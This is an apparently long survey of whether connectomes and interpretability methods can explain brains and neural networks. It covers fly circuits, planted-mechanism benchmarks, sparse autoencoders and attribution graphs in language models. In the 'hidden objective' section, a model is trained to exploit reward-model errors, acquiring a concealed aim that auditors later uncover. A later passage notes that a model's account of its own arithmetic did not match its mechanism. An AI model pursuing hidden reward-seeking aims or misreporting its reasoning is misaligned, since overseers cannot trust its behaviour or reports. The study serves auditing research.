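Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial networks, where they knew the right answer. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then gave a second network the wiring of the first and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely connected, so a wiring diagram of a brain rules out many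 possible mechanisms.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of how many recordings are needed to remove the remaining ambiguity. One simulated network, the "teacher", stood in for the brain. A "student" network had the same wiring but was not given the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They recorded some of the teacher's neurons, adjusted the student until it matched them, and checked its predictions for the rest. They tested several networks, including two that follow the wiring of real fly circuits, one for movement in larvae and one for sense of direction in adults.

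*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, the preprint on the same work, reports that a connectome was often not enough to determine activity, even with a known task. But once the student matched a small number of recorded neurons, it predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number required depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many separate patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is always a mixture of five patterns, a few well-chosen neurons can show how strong each pattern is at any moment, and the wiring constrains how those patterns appear in all the other neurons. Without the connectome, the student could match the recorded neurons and still fail to predict the rest.

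This is encouraging for the study of larger brains, where recording every neuron is not feasible. The theory even indicates which neurons to record first. But it assumes that the student has the right kind of neuron and the complete wiring, and a real connectome can omit connections that matter, as the worm's peptides show.

### Predictions that came with explanations

Some writers doubt that these methods can lead to an understanding of brains. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that reverse engineering assumes a system is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, meaning that its parts interact only weakly with each other. Engineers build machines that way, but he says the parts of a brain evolved together and interact strongly, so there may be no natural way to divide them. A function can be spread over many structures, each of which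 can serve many functions. He concludes that scientists should abandon the assumption that they can analyse, understand and duplicate complex cognitive systems by taking them apart.

Results from fly research count against the general form of this argument. Kyllmann and Keesey describe several short explanations that came directly from the fly's wiring and then held up in experiments. For example, researchers had thought that visual neurons called Dm3 spread across the optic lobe at random. The connectome showed three subtypes, each aligned with a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. A researcher predicted from their connections that they form a circuit for seeing shapes and edges, and recordings from living flies later confirmed this.

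Another case concerns how aggression affects vision in flies. Two channels carry information about fly-sized objects, and two subtypes of a neuron called TuTuA connect them in opposite directions, each taking input from one channel and inhibiting the other. This wiring looks like a switch, with one channel suppressing the other. The connectome also showed that neurons involved in aggression connect to the switch, which suggested that an aggressive fly would see other flies differently. When researchers used light to make flies aggressive, the flies' behaviour did depend on the switch. The mechanism is simple enough to state in a sentence, and it predicted the result of the experiment before anyone had done it.

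A third proposal concerns a cell type called LT52, which probably stops the fly from chasing its own leg while grooming. LT52 cells get signals from the fly's front legs through a short chain of neurons and seem to inhibit the cells that steer the fly towards moving objects. Recordings show that LT52 cells respond strongly to the fly's own movements, but nobody has yet shown that silencing them changes the fly's steering, which would be the decisive test.

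Models that predict well have not always brought this kind of insight. Shiu's simulation can be used to identify the neurons that matter for feeding, but the complete model has tens of millions of connections and is only slightly easier to understand than the fly. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. The model was trained on recordings of responses to moving stripes, but it also predicts responses to quite different images. It can suggest what particular cell types do, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that its parts work as the mouse's do, for the same reason that matching a lobster's rhythm doesn't reveal the strengths of its synapses.

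Most of the best explanations come from the fly's visual system, which is unusually regular. Kyllmann and Keesey write that researchers can reduce its tens of thousands of neurons to a few hundred types because the same columns repeat across the eye. In their September 2026 review, they still call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a nervous system works. A connectome is a snapshot of one animal that leaves out chemical signals, learning and changes of state, and even for the worm only a handful exist. A mouse has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 850,000 times as many. Many neuroscientists have hoped that the mammalian cortex also consists of one basic column repeated many times, which would make its size matter much less. Schierwagen points to findings that cast doubt on this uniformity.

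## Neural networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Jonas and Kording's test needs a machine that people already understand, so nobody can run it on an ordinary trained network. Researchers instead make networks whose mechanism they chose themselves. This planted mechanism serves as the known answer, as the textbook account of the microprocessor did in the original test. Planted networks are also more like the networks researchers want to explain than the chip was, because they have the same kinds of units, layers and weights.

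### A network in place of a brain

A network's architecture, the layout of its layers and connections, is the easiest thing to fix in advance. Neuroscientists often compare image-recognition networks with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, and treat the network that best predicts the recordings as the best model of the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this practice in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with a network whose architecture was known.

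Han and colleagues used six network designs. Three were convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the whole image. A fourth, CORnet-S, added recurrent connections, which feed signals back into earlier stages of processing. The fifth used attention, which lets any patch of an image draw information from any other, and the sixth mixed information between patches in a fixed way. They used each design in turn as a stand-in for the brain, showing it 3,200 images of synthetic objects and recording 3,000 units in each layer. They then tried to predict each unit's response from a weighted sum of the units in every candidate network. One candidate always had the same design as the stand-in, usually with weights from a separate training run.

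These conditions were far better than a laboratory's, since the recordings had no noise and the candidates included the right design. The right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers in three of the networks. In some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the highest score went to CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist with that result would have reported feedback connections that don't exist. A different score, which compares how similarly two networks represent the relationships between images, was highest for the right design for every target, though some wrong designs came close.

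No candidate model will ever have exactly the brain's design, so neuroscientists usually ask broader questions, such as whether the visual cortex works more like convolution or attention. Han and colleagues tested whether comparing models can answer this kind of question. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 attention-based ones with target networks whose designs they had left out of the candidates. The two families' image-pair scores did not differ significantly on seven layers of a convolutional target and seven layers of an attention-based one.

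Realistic pictures separated the designs better than textures and noise did, and recording more units helped. But there may not be much room for improvement, because AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, already predicts a macaque's visual cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. Its score would be about the same if the cortex were an AlexNet.

### Programs compiled into weights

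Two networks with the same architecture can compute different things, so a stricter test also fixes the procedure the network carries out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each symbol in its input and updates the lists layer by layer. Attention layers move information between positions by taking weighted averages, and the other layers process each position separately. Gail Weiss and colleagues had earlier designed RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer. Tracr translates a RASP program into transformer weights, much as a compiler turns source code into instructions for a chip.

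One example program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer writes a 1 at every x and a 0 everywhere else. An attention layer then averages these values over the current and earlier positions, which gives the fraction. The compiled network uses 14 numbers per position, 12 to encode the input and 2 to hold the program's variables.

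In a compiled network, unlike a trained one, most weights are zero and each variable has a place of its own. A trained network often packs more features into a layer than the layer has numbers, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the lists of numbers. They used gradient descent to learn a conversion between the full list and a shorter one, freezing all the other weights and penalizing any layer whose output strayed from the original's. The letter-counting network worked about as well with six numbers per position as with 14. In an eight-number version, the compression discarded the codes for a, b and c, which the task doesn't need.

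Compression worked less well on a sorting program, which finds each number's place by counting how many others are smaller, then moves the number there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its internal activity no longer matched the original's. The compiled network has a separate slot for each possible place, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a single quantity. A method that reported the original encoding would have been wrong about the compressed network, even though it agreed with the program. Lindner and colleagues had a more realistic network but no longer had an exact answer to check a method against. They advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

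### Training a network to follow a program

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks with both learned weights and a known procedure. Their training method relies on an experiment called an interchange intervention, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with the sum 17 + 25. Adding the units gives 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second gives 32 instead of 42. If a network adds in the same way, replacing the part of its activity that represents the carry with the corresponding activity from the second sum should have the same effect.

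Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to a part of the network, then used gradient descent to make swapping activity in that part affect the output as swapping the step's value would in the program. An earlier version of this training ignored the unassigned parts. If the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned part holds 3x, two unassigned parts could hold x and −x, which cancel out. The network would pass every test of the assigned part, yet changing only one of the other two would make the answer wrong. The stricter version also swaps activity in the unassigned parts and penalises any effect on the output.

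The result was 86 small transformers with known circuits. All but one follow programs that Tracr compiled. The exception completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to", where the answer is Ann. In the example Gupta and colleagues examined, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network.

They tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of these networks, scoring each method by how reliably it ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns by gradient descent which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, did poorly.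 A refined version that averages several such estimates did about as well as ACDC and needs less computation on large models.

This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They continued until every swap in a validation set gave the right result, and the gradients became very small, which may have handicapped the methods that depend on gradients. They call their networks a worst-case test because a method that fails on them will not work on the largest models, but that doesn't follow if the method failed because of a quirk of the training.

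The benchmark that Mueller and colleagues built includes a network of this kind alongside four ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary ones, so a circuit's score there depends on how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of many sizes. The sentence-completion task allows a comparison between the two ways of scoring:

| Method | Known circuit: how well it ranks true connections (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | GPT-2 Small: mismatch with the full model (0 is best) |
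|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measuring the effect of each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching with averaging (better of two versions) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Tracing which parts' outputs resemble later parts' inputs | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Measuring each connection directly gave the best circuits for GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections separately misses their joint effects. Tracing similar outputs and inputs did fairly well on the known circuit but poorly on GPT-2. One known circuit isn't enough to rank the methods, but the table shows that a method can reproduce behaviour well without being good at finding the mechanism.

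Methods have improved since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition built on this benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable.

### A network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights also has a known mechanism, in the sense that it has learned nothing. It serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If a method gives equally impressive explanations for a trained network and a random one, those explanations are not evidence of what training produced.

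Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and made copies of each with random weights that matched the average and spread of the trained ones. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity that ordinary text produced in the trained and random models.

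Researchers usually judge a feature by asking another language model to describe, from examples, what activates it. Heap and colleagues then had that model use the description to tell which passages had the right words marked as activating the feature. By this measure, features from random networks were about as interpretable as features from trained ones. Only a second control, which replaced every word of the input with fresh random noise, scored much lower. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

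The likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A random network still converts occurrences of the same word into related patterns of activity, which an autoencoder can recover. Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that random networks can preserve or even amplify such structure, but they left open whether preservation or amplification matters more in transformers.

Their study does not show that features from trained networks are worthless. In random networks, each feature tended to respond to one word fragment or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of fragments, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The standard score missed this difference because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

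### Too many explanations

Even with complete access to a very small network, researchers may not be able to single out one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the sum bit of the half adder. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

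Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. It can be read as an OR gate if activity above 0.5 counts as "on", or as an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Even after they kept only readings that were consistent from layer to layer, the circuits had an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

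They also worked in the other direction, starting from a procedure and looking for it in the network. They used interchange interventions to test two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations rose steeply as the hidden layers got wider. With two neurons per layer, the median network had 38 circuit explanations, and with five it had 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow these to one. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but this effect levelled off after four gates. They also examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only in its last few layers, and found 3,209 there.

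It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Apart from a little added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different gates can match a neuron by chance. A richer task should rule out more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in larger models but say this would need to be demonstrated.

It is also debatable whether having several explanations matters. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. By the standard used here, extra explanations are harmless if they all lead to the same predictions, repairs and redesigns. They are a problem if an engineer would replace a neuron under one explanation but leave it alone under another, which can happen when the two explanations place the same step in different neurons.

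*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes a more general argument. To check whether a network follows an algorithm, investigators need a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that if the map can be any function, it can fit any algorithm to any network, under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, each input must produce a different pattern of activity, and for each output, some pattern must produce it. The map can then identify the input from the network's activity, calculate what the algorithm would do, and write back activity that gives the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm even if the network doesn't. In experiments, such maps made randomly initialised models match an algorithm in more than 80% of swaps.

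Restricting the map to linear functions, which only stretch, rotate and combine directions, removes this problem. But a linear map will miss any information that the network stores nonlinearly. Entrants in the BlackboxNLP competition got substantially better at locating variables when they used nonlinear methods. These methods may have found information that a linear map misses, or the maps may have done some of the computing themselves. Running the same methods on networks with random weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

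### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic exercise by planting an aim in a full language model. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers. The team first trained a chatbot on documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models favour.

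Four teams who knew none of this then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer can, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose bad behaviour, and searches of the training data.

This is good evidence that investigators with enough access can find a planted aim in a large model. It is weaker evidence that reading weights can reveal one, because the training data contained plain-English descriptions of the mistakes, and an undesired aim that arose by accident might leave no such documents. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain some of the result. The successful teams learned what the model was trying to do, which answers Marr's computational question, but they did not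 have to explain how its weights produced that behaviour.

### Comparing algorithms and starting from one

Researchers can sometimes tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, then test whether the network's internal activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

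To check the method, Sun and Toneva used Gupta and colleagues' technique to build six known procedures into neural networks, making 100 networks for each. Every procedure decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list, and two count the numbers to detect duplicates. Pairs of networks that shared a procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

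They then applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentence-completion task from Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, investigators could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. However, a couple of the smaller Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models. The method also requires knowing which parts of a real model lie outside the circuit, and Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier studies.

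In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping the mechanism known throughout training. To recognise textures such as gravel or cloth, they set a network's starting weights so that it carries out a known algorithm, which measures statistics of the image at several scales and orientations. They then train it on real images while limiting how far the weights can move. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an upper bound on the gap between the network's error on new images and its error on training images grows with the distance the weights move. Limiting that distance therefore gives a tighter bound as well as making the network easier to understand.

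Zhang and colleagues claim only that the network roughly retains its original interpretation. Their limit applies to how far the weights move, and a small change in weights could still alter an important step. Lindner and colleagues' sorting network changed its encoding even though most of its weights were frozen. The approach also needs a good algorithm to start from, and nobody has one for writing an essay or holding a conversation.

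### Tidy mechanisms

Most planted networks perform one task, and their designers chose where each step happens. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, and one component may serve many of them. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because their networks have too few features for the result to mean much. They suggest planting many circuits in each network, which would make the networks more like real models.

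Gupta and colleagues also tested their networks by setting components' activity to zero, and some components outside the planted circuits affected the output. They note that researchers widely consider this kind of test unreliable, but also that the planted circuits may not fully describe how the networks work.

A harder problem to fix is that people can only plant mechanisms they know how to describe. Every compiled network begins as a short program, so it has a short explanation. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that skill at Go has no such explanation, and the same may be true of much of what language models learn. A perfect score on planted networks would show that a method can find a short description where one exists, but not what it does when there is none. In that case, it might still return a neat circuit.

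## How much of trained language models has been explained

Researchers who explain part of an ordinary language model have no planted mechanism to compare their explanation with, but they can test whether it predicts new behaviour and whether changing the parts it describes has the expected effect. The trained network that has done best on these tests is tiny and does only one kind of sum.

### Addition on a circle

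Clock arithmetic wraps round, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add in this way on a dial with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network soon memorised these but kept failing on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer those correctly too. Researchers call this late improvement *grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had been happening inside the network in the meantime.

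They found that the finished network does trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using two identities from school mathematics:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

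One circle would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high lies 112/113 of a full turn from the right one, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

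The evidence for this account is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. The network has more than 200,000 weights, yet when they replaced its scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

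The explanation also resolved the puzzle about timing. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did throughout training with only the five frequencies, and how badly without them. Both measures changed smoothly long before the sudden improvement. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the trigonometric mechanism alongside them. The sudden improvement came last, once a training rule that shrinks weights had removed the memorised answers.

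### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the set-up led to a different procedure. They trained similar networks on a dial of 59 numbers. Attention normally varies with the input, which lets a transformer multiply two quantities, as the identities above require. In one version they held attention constant. The network still put the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles, which gives a point inside the circle.

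A clock face shows why this works. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The method's weakness is pairs of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, though the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

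Zhong and colleagues confirmed this prediction by cutting the network down to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza procedure would. With three circles, which are weak on different inputs, accuracy was 91.4%. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the cut-down network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. When the researchers varied attention strength and network width, the networks switched sharply from learning one procedure to learning the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza procedure in parallel.

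McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If you know a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13, you can work out its remainder after division by 91, because only one candidate fits both. A neuron tuned to one frequency does something similar but less exact, responding to a group of roughly equivalent numbers. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. They show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, and found this growth in plain layered networks, Clocks and Pizzas alike.

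Both papers can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The general account predicts how many circles a network will learn on a bigger dial. Only the specific account predicts which sums will go wrong after somebody damages a circle, so someone repairing the network would want to know which kind of network it is.

Multiplication on the same kind of dial seemed to have no such tidy solution, because the networks appeared to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used the waves natural to addition. On a dial with a prime number of positions, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. On a dial of seven with base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the paper reorders the numbers by exponent, the network's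 internal pattern is sparse again and its neurons fall into clean groups, so the network did have a short description that earlier researchers had missed.

### Who gets the book

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has roughly 120 million weights and was the first real language model in which anyone traced a behaviour from end to end. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it performs a sentence-completion task that Gupta and colleagues later planted in a network. In the task, Ann and Tom arrive, Tom hands over a book, and the model has to name Ann as the recipient. Wang's group looked for the heads responsible among the model's 144 attention heads, which are units that move information from one word to another.

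The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the basic procedure, some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces a third group's attention to "Tom". The third group copies whichever name it attends to most, which is now "Ann".

Wang and colleagues found that the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. If the model relies on repetition, as their explanation holds, an extra sentence that mentions Ann again should cause errors. When they added such sentences, the model preferred the wrong name about 23% of the time, up from less than 1%.

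When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the job. A lesion experiment like the one Jonas and Kording ran on the microprocessor would have made the copying heads look unimportant. Wang and colleagues also found combinations of parts whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, so their account was still incomplete.

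Even a complete account would cover only one sentence pattern, which took a team of researchers months to explain, while GPT-2 Small can continue any English text. Knowing the circuit also doesn't explain much about what its heads do on other text. To explain more than one behaviour at a time, researchers needed a better way of dividing a model into parts.

### A dictionary for a model's activity

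Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because most of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to superposition, which sparse autoencoders are meant to undo. The method assumes that a model has a very large number of features but uses only a few at any moment.

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers x that represents a model's activity at one word, and converts it into a much longer list f, in which each entry is the strength of one feature. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training minimises

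‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the activity exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third. If the two numbers usually occur in this ratio, the third direction probably represents something important to the model's computation, and the researcher has found it without knowing in advance what to look for.

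The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. With one feature of strength s, the quantity to minimise is (5 − s)² + λs, and the best s is 5 − λ/2 rather than 5. The penalty can leave gaps in features for broad concepts too. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on some words that do. A feature for one particular word can include the fact that the word begins with S, which makes the general feature redundant there and lowers the total penalty. Somebody who relied on the general feature would miss those words. Later versions of the method avoid the underestimate by keeping only the strongest few features, but the pressure to use few features remains.

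Anthropic's team began in 2023 with a one-layer model and a dictionary of 4,096 features. By May 2024 it had built a dictionary of 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Some features were very specific, such as one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the team set that feature to a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical word, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity.

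That dictionary was far from complete. About two thirds of its features never became active. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and measured what it missed by replacing the model's original activity with the dictionary's reconstruction. GPT-4's predictions got worse, to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

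The features also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same activity from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, changing only the random starting point. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, two runs shared only about 30% of them. This makes it hard to treat a dictionary as an inventory of the model's own concepts. A convincing label is weak evidence that the model uses a feature, as the tests on random networks had already suggested.

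### Two disappointments

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. The team compared them with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training examples. Detectors that used about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training examples well but did clearly worse on new kinds of request.

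The team then trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. It did worse than a probe trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder had discarded information that the task needed. Training the autoencoder on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap. The team gave the method a lower priority but still found the features useful for exploring data, for example to notice accidental patterns in a set of examples.

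This result is weak evidence about explanation, because a linear probe can show that information about harmful intent is present without showing how the model computes or uses it. But a dictionary of the model's real concepts should have been a good place to look for harmful intent, so the failure suggests that these dictionaries did not contain the model's real concepts.

The other disappointment was a small project that tried to get an explanation of GPT-2 Small that somebody could write out as a procedure. It used a method that Samuel Marks and colleagues had published for linking features into circuits without choosing a behaviour in advance. The method estimates a feature's contribution by multiplying its strength by the rate at which the model's loss changes with that strength, and estimates the connections between features in much the same way. Marks and colleagues had already used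 it to repair a classifier that relied on people's gender when it was supposed to identify their profession.

The project looked at five familiar phrases and asked which feature contributed most to the next word:

| Phrase | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
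| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised linking words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

The top feature correctly matched the next word in only two cases, and even in those, features in earlier layers didn't help explain the prediction. Of the three that contributed most to predicting the closing bracket, two had no clear meaning and the third responded to casual exclamations. The project's leader concluded that features found separately at each layer cannot be linked into a full explanation.

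Five phrases, one model and one person's reading of the labels can't establish that. Disabling certain features had sensible effects, which confirmed that those features mattered. But as often happens, each part of the circuit looked suggestive while the circuit as a whole did not explain anything.

### Following an answer through Claude

Anthropic's next method, published in March 2025, was designed to connect the layers. The researchers trained an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the calculations of the model's neuron layers rather than rebuild the activity at one point. A feature that it detects at one layer can contribute directly to all the later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each influences the others and the answer. They group related features by hand and check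 the result by changing those features in the original model.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was not simply recalling a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

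Another prompt was 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The second group was doing addition modulo 10, though nobody had trained the model specifically to do arithmetic. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which did not match its own mechanism.

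These explanations are better than the GPT-2 project's because a person can state them in a sentence and use them to predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Working out a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours.

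The method has two built-in gaps. Wherever the transcoder fails to match the original calculation, the graph contains an error term that has an effect but no interpretation. The graph also takes the model's attention as given, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word, which was the main thing to explain in the circuit for Ann and Tom.

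### Training a model to be easier to read

All these methods try to untangle a model after training. In November 2025, OpenAI published small models trained with most weights forced to zero, so there was less to untangle. In the sparsest ones, Leo Gao and colleagues left only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. They devised 20 simple Python tasks and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do each one to a fixed standard.

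In the circuit for closing quotation marks, one neuron near the start of the network detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, so the model closes the string with the right kind. Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long stretch of text would dilute the average and mislead the model.

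Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. But the approach stopped working well above some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability.

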